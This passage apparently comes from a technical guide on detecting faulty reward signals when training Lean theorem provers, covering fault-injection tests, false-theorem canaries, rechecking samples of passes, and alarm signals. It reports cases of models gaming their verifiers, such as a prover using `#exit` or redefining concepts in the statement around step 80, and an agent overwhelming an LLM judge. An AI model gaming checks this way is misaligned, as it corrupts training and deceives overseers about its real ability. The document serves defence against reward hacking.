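The test uses three attempts. The first is a valid proof that normally takes several seconds to check. The second is a copy with its last step broken, so that Lean still does most of the work before it reaches the error. The third is empty, with nothing after `by`. The test sends all three through the complete pipeline, from the worker to the number that reaches the training code, and repeats this under each fault below. Each cell gives the score, then the cause that the harness should record.

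| Fault | Valid proof | Invalid proof | Empty proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, accepted | 0, rejected | 0, rejected |
| Heartbeat limit far below what the proof needs | 0, heartbeat limit | 0, heartbeat limit | 0, rejected or heartbeat limit |
| Memory cap too low to load Mathlib | 0, out of memory | 0, out of memory | 0, out of memory |
| Worker killed during the check | 0, killed | 0, killed | 0, killed |
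| Reply cut off halfway | 0, incomplete reply | 0, incomplete reply | 0, incomplete reply |
| Connection dropped before the reply | 0, lost connection | 0, lost connection | 0, lost connection |
| Lean never answers | 0, timeout | 0, timeout | 0, timeout |
| Kernel replay killed | 0, replay unfinished | 0, rejected | 0, rejected |

No team seems to have published a test like this for a Lean harness. The expected results follow from the scoring rules in the previous two sections, not from an experiment.

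The row without a fault matters as much as the others, because a harness that rejects everything gets a perfect score on the rest of the table. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives an example from another field, in which the JSON validator `jsonschema` accepted none of 80 deliberately bad inputs. It had failed to parse any of them, so it never tested their contents.

Submitting an empty proof can reveal rewards that don't depend on what the model wrote. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that in 2.5% of tasks the grader applied the reference solution before running the tests. An agent that submitted nothing could presumably have passed those tasks.

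A few details make the test harder to pass by luck:

- Run each faulty check straight after a successful check of the same theorem on the same worker. A stale flag, file or reply will then show up as a pass.
- Turn retries off for the first round. With retries on, the valid proof may score 1 if a rerun accepts it, but the other two should still score 0.
- Kill workers at random moments, including after Lean has finished and before the reply has left the machine. If the harness mishandles a kill during 1% of the running time, 300 random kills have a 95% chance of hitting that window.
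- Send a batch of known size and count the results that come back, since a harness can also lose a job from the total.

Some of these faults are awkward to produce with real Lean, especially for an empty proof that finishes almost immediately. A stand-in program that, on command, hangs, exits with code 137 or prints half a reply can replace Lean in these tests.

The downloadable test files from Lean Kernel Arena are useful for testing the kernel replay. They include a valid proof, `ite-taken-branch`, which takes the official kernel about 19 seconds of processor time, and an invalid counterpart, which takes about 7. With a two-second limit, the replay should time out on both, and neither should count as a pass.

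### Comparing a loose check with a strict one

Planned faults cover only the failures that somebody thought of. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray uses a broader method, fuzzing, in which a program generates many awkward inputs. Ray ran these inputs through deliberately faulty verifiers and stricter ones, looking for cases that only the faulty ones accepted. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in JSON and 56% in code, while the stricter ones accepted none of the same cases.

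The tests included infinite loops, but they provide little evidence about timeouts. Adding a timeout was the last of four repairs to the code verifier, and the first two had already reduced its false passes to zero.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a case closer to an exhausted checker. An agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging part of the result and led to false passes. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style. They also test their verifier by altering correct runs in known ways, some harmless and some not.

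The starting model is another good source of test cases. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled programs from the base model and flagged those that passed the ordinary tests but failed a larger set. A Lean team can likewise sample proofs and flag those that pass its fast checks but fail its strict ones. The sample shows only faults the model already triggers, so a clean result does not rule out faults it may trigger later.

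### Canaries

A canary is a task that no honest attempt can pass. In May 2025, after the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager proposed adding theorem statements known to be false to the training set. If the checker accepts a "proof" of one, the checker is faulty. A variant adds both a statement and its negation, and raises an alarm if both pass.

Programming researchers have since built canaries on a large scale. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes tasks from two established benchmarks and changes one expected test result, or adds a test that contradicts another, so that no program that follows the specification can pass. In *Truthgate* (2026), which uses some of these tasks, every pass on an altered task counts as cheating, and the unaltered originals show what honest passes look like. No published report seems to describe a Lean team using canaries during training.

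A Lean canary can have the same structure:

```
theorem original (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) : n < n * n := by sorry
theorem canary (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : n < n * n := by sorry

theorem canary_is_false : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, 0 < n → n < n * n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 1 (by decide)) (by decide)
```

The original is true. The canary weakens one of its assumptions and fails only when n is 1, so it does not look absurd. The last theorem proves that the canary is false.

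The negation has to cover the whole statement, including the "for all". Putting ¬ in front of only the conclusion would give "n is never less than n × n", which is also false. And if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, a prover can validly prove both the conclusion and its opposite, which would set off a false alarm.

Canaries can be broken too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 altered tasks of one kind and 66 of 348 of the other because the alteration had damaged the test file. In Lean, a canary that does not compile will never pass, so it gives no warning. Each canary needs a statement that compiles and a refutation that passes the strict check. Its `sorry` version should also stay out of the environment that other proofs use, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a prover can cite such a statement as if it were proved.

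Testing with a statement and its negation doesn't require knowing which is true. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) already tries to prove each statement or its negation, and an unresolved statement gives no signal. Such a system could occasionally attempt the opposite side after a success to check whether both pass, though this is only a suggestion. This test would be less sensitive than a known falsehood, because a false pass goes unnoticed until the model has also proved the true side.

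### Will a model try to prove something false?

In reply to the proposal, Jason Rute said that, as he recalled, competitions for conventional theorem provers begin with a soundness check of this kind. He expected the check to be harder with language models, which may not try to prove a blatantly false statement but might try to prove a less obviously false one.

Some provers are even told to give up. In the tree search in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the model must judge whether a statement is provable and answer "UNPROVABLE" if it is not. A model that does this well will not attempt most canaries, so it will not produce the long calculations and automated tactics that exhaust the checker.

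There is some evidence that AI agents put real effort into proving subtly false statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI agent that helped build a Lean library for statistical learning theory. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing more drastic restructurings until a person found counterexamples. These are only three cases, and the agent was building a library, not training on a reward.

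Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the closest thing to a canary test of Lean provers. They tried two models on 20 benchmark problems whose statements were unprovable because of mistakes. Neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had exploited the `apply?` bug, nor Kimina-Prover-8B solved any of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, the models solved three and two, respectively. The result is reassuring but weak, since a harness that falsely passed 10% of such problems would still have a 12% chance of passing none of the 20. The same audit found 79 counterexamples to benchmark statements, some repeated across versions, and the disproved statements could be used as canaries.

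GasStationManager also worried that a team that throws away every model a canary catches might be left with models that "evolved" to avoid canaries, but did not know whether this was realistic. Restarting training with new random seeds until no canary catches the model would select for models that use the fault only on real problems, whereas repairing the harness removes the reward for using the fault.

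It also seems wise to leave canary attempts out of the training update. A false pass on a canary would otherwise receive a large advantage, and penalizing it would teach the model to recognize canaries. Nobody appears to have tested either precaution on a prover.

### How many canary attempts are enough

If a fault produces a false pass on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

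| False passes per attempt | Canary attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that canaries trigger the fault as often as real problems do. If the model tries less hard on canaries and triggers the fault a tenth as often, the middle row needs about 30,000 attempts.

The number of different canaries sharing those attempts also matters. Suppose the fault affects only one statement in 50, but occurs in 5% of attempts on that statement. The average rate is still 0.1%. If about 3,000 attempts are spread over 10 canaries, the test will miss the fault at least 82% of the time, because probably none of the 10 is affected. With 187 canaries and 16 attempts each, the chance of detection is 88%.

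This is slow during training. With one canary group of 16 in each step's batch of 1,024 proofs, reaching 3,000 attempts takes 188 steps, and by then the same fault has probably given about 190 false passes on real problems. It is better to run most of the canaries on the starting model. Checking 3,000 attempts takes about 20 minutes at the speed Milikic and colleagues report for 64 Lean workers. A smaller number of canaries during training can then reveal faults the model discovers later.

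### Why the reward curve is not enough

Reward often rises because the model is getting better, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the ordinary training record cannot show whether this is the reason. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every answer it accepts correct in one and some of them wrong in the other. The verifier would give the same rewards in both, so training would produce the same answers, scores and model updates. Any monitor that sees only this record would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both.

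The proof assumes that the record contains no other evidence about correctness. A harness can collect such evidence by saving the exit code, the result of the theorem lookup, the running time and the peak memory with every score, and by running the strict check on some passes.

A common safeguard is to measure progress on problems separate from the training set. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this every five training steps and compares the score with the reward. The two rose together in all its runs, which suggests that the model wasn't just earning partial credit. But if the same harness scores both sets of problems, this comparison can't reveal that the harness counts crashes as successful proofs.

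### Signals worth an alarm

| Signal | Innocent causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A pass with no theorem found | The proof put the theorem in a namespace, which changed its full name; the lookup read the wrong folder | Search the compiled file for the full name |
| Passes bunched near the time or memory limit | Slow valid proofs; a busy machine; a clock that includes time spent in the queue | Rerun them alone with a higher limit |
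| Runs without a verdict rising along with reward | Longer proofs; harder problems; a new Lean version; more lost machines | Split the count by cause and by theorem |
| The fast check passes proofs that the strict check does not | The strict check timed out; it used another Lean version; it misjudged a harmless change to the statement | Separate rejections from unfinished checks |

These signals follow from how the faults work. No published study measures how reliably they reveal a Lean harness that passes missing verdicts.

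A pass with no theorem is the clearest of the four. The strict rule forbids it, so a single case is enough reason to investigate. A pass recorded with a non-zero exit code is just as serious.

The timing of passes is less conclusive. A harness that counts timeouts as passes produces a spike exactly at the time limit, whereas slow valid proofs should thin out gradually towards it. Milikic and colleagues found such proofs on both sides of the limit in their longer rechecks. If the limit is very short, as in Kim and Yun's five-second runs, even fairly simple proofs will finish close to it. A stack overflow can happen within a second, so a harness that counts crashes but not timeouts as passes may show no spike.

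Before training, a team needs to measure how often proof checks end without a verdict, so that it has a baseline. Later changes can still be ambiguous, as in Milikic and colleagues' training run with the weakest guesser. The share of proofs that got a real Lean verdict in time fell from 37% at step 25 to 29% at step 125, while the guesser's false-pass rate rose from 88% to 99%. That combination would be worrying, but the share with a real verdict recovered to 33% by step 250, and the paper does not explain the dip.

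*GAR* (2025), a method for training Lean provers, measures the share of theorems for which at least one of 16 proofs alters the statement. This warning sign is different from missing verdicts, but the same log can record both.

### Rechecking a sample of passes

The gap between the fast and strict scores is the most useful signal, because it doesn't depend on the model attempting false statements. Suppose 30% of all attempts pass with valid proofs and another 0.1% pass falsely. About one pass in 300 is false, so rechecking 900 passes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. Three batches of 1,024 attempts provide enough passes for this check, compared with the 188 batches needed for the canaries above.

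A team that can't recheck every pass should recheck a random sample as well as the passes from groups with few other passes, because it can estimate the overall rate of false passes only from the random sample.

Unlike rechecking, canaries can catch a fault that both checks share. If a canary also passes the strict check, either its refutation is wrong or Lean has a serious bug.

The recheck should use the same version of Lean as the original check. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs with both Lean 4.9.0-rc1 and 4.15.0. The verdict changed for 259 of them, and 247 of those went from valid to invalid. A team that rechecks with a newer version could therefore see about 1% of verdicts change even if its harness works correctly.

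The results can also feed back into training. Moya and colleagues add a correction to each update, based on answers audited for correctness. In their language-model experiment, reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this. If a strict check covers every pass, it is simpler to use its result as the score.

### A surge at step 80

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* contains the best account so far of a team catching a faulty Lean reward during training. Around step 80, the pass rate on training problems jumped. The team found that its harness checked whether the proof compiled and kept the target theorem, but let the model edit everything around the theorem, which the model had learned to exploit. The paper lists nine kinds of cheating, none of which involves a timeout or a crash. They include redefining the concepts in the statement and stopping Lean with `#exit` before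 it reaches the theorem.

The team added the syntax-tree check and restarted training from step 80. It then had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that passed | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiled the proof | 1,003 | 715 |
| It also kept the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| It also passed the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

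A team that watched only the old score would have kept the wrong model. The repair lowered that score from 98% to 69%, but the number of good proofs on the strict score rose by about three quarters.

The surge could also have come from a real breakthrough, but it gave the team a reason to read the proofs. A fault that spreads slowly might never produce such a surge, so regular rechecks are safer than waiting for one.

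### After finding a fault

The first step after a false pass is found is to stop scoring and pause the model updates, since every further update can reinforce the fault. The next steps are to keep the worker logs, the compiled files and the exact version of the harness, reproduce the false pass, repair the code, and add the case to the tests that run before training. This order is based on reasoning, because no published account covers the whole process for a Lean prover.

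The next step is to recheck every stored pass, which is possible only if the pipeline saved the proofs and not just the scores. A run of 250 steps with about 300 passes each produces about 75,000 proofs. At comparator's 20 seconds per proof, 64 cores would need about six and a half hours to recheck them. The training data should then exclude proofs that fail and proofs that still get no verdict, because nobody has shown that the latter are valid.

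False passes also affect data that contains no false proofs. If the team used pass rates to choose which theorems to train on, or trained a second model to predict Lean's verdicts, it needs to reselect the theorems or retrain the model using the corrected results. *LEGO-RL* removes tasks from the training pool when the grader itself supplies the solution.

The team will find it harder to decide whether to return to an earlier model. Continuing to train with a repaired harness stops rewarding the habit but may not remove it. False passes encouraged the habit most on theorems that the model never proves. Every attempt at those theorems now scores 0, so GRPO does nothing there to discourage it. This is a reason to go back to a point before false passes became common, which the team can find by sorting the rechecked proofs by training step.

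Going back to the start of the surge may not be far enough. In the repaired LongCat run, 203 of the 702 proofs that compiled and kept the theorem still failed the syntax-tree check. Some may be harmless proofs that the check is too strict to allow, but others could come from cheating the model had already learned by step 80. The paper does not report how often the model cheated at that step. Before choosing a saved model, a team can have it write proofs for a few hundred problems and run the strict check on every apparent success.

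If the faulty harness also produced published results, the correction should list the affected problems and give the count before and after, as Vamshi and Yang did in their audit. It should also name the fault and the version of Lean, so other teams with the same code can check theirs.
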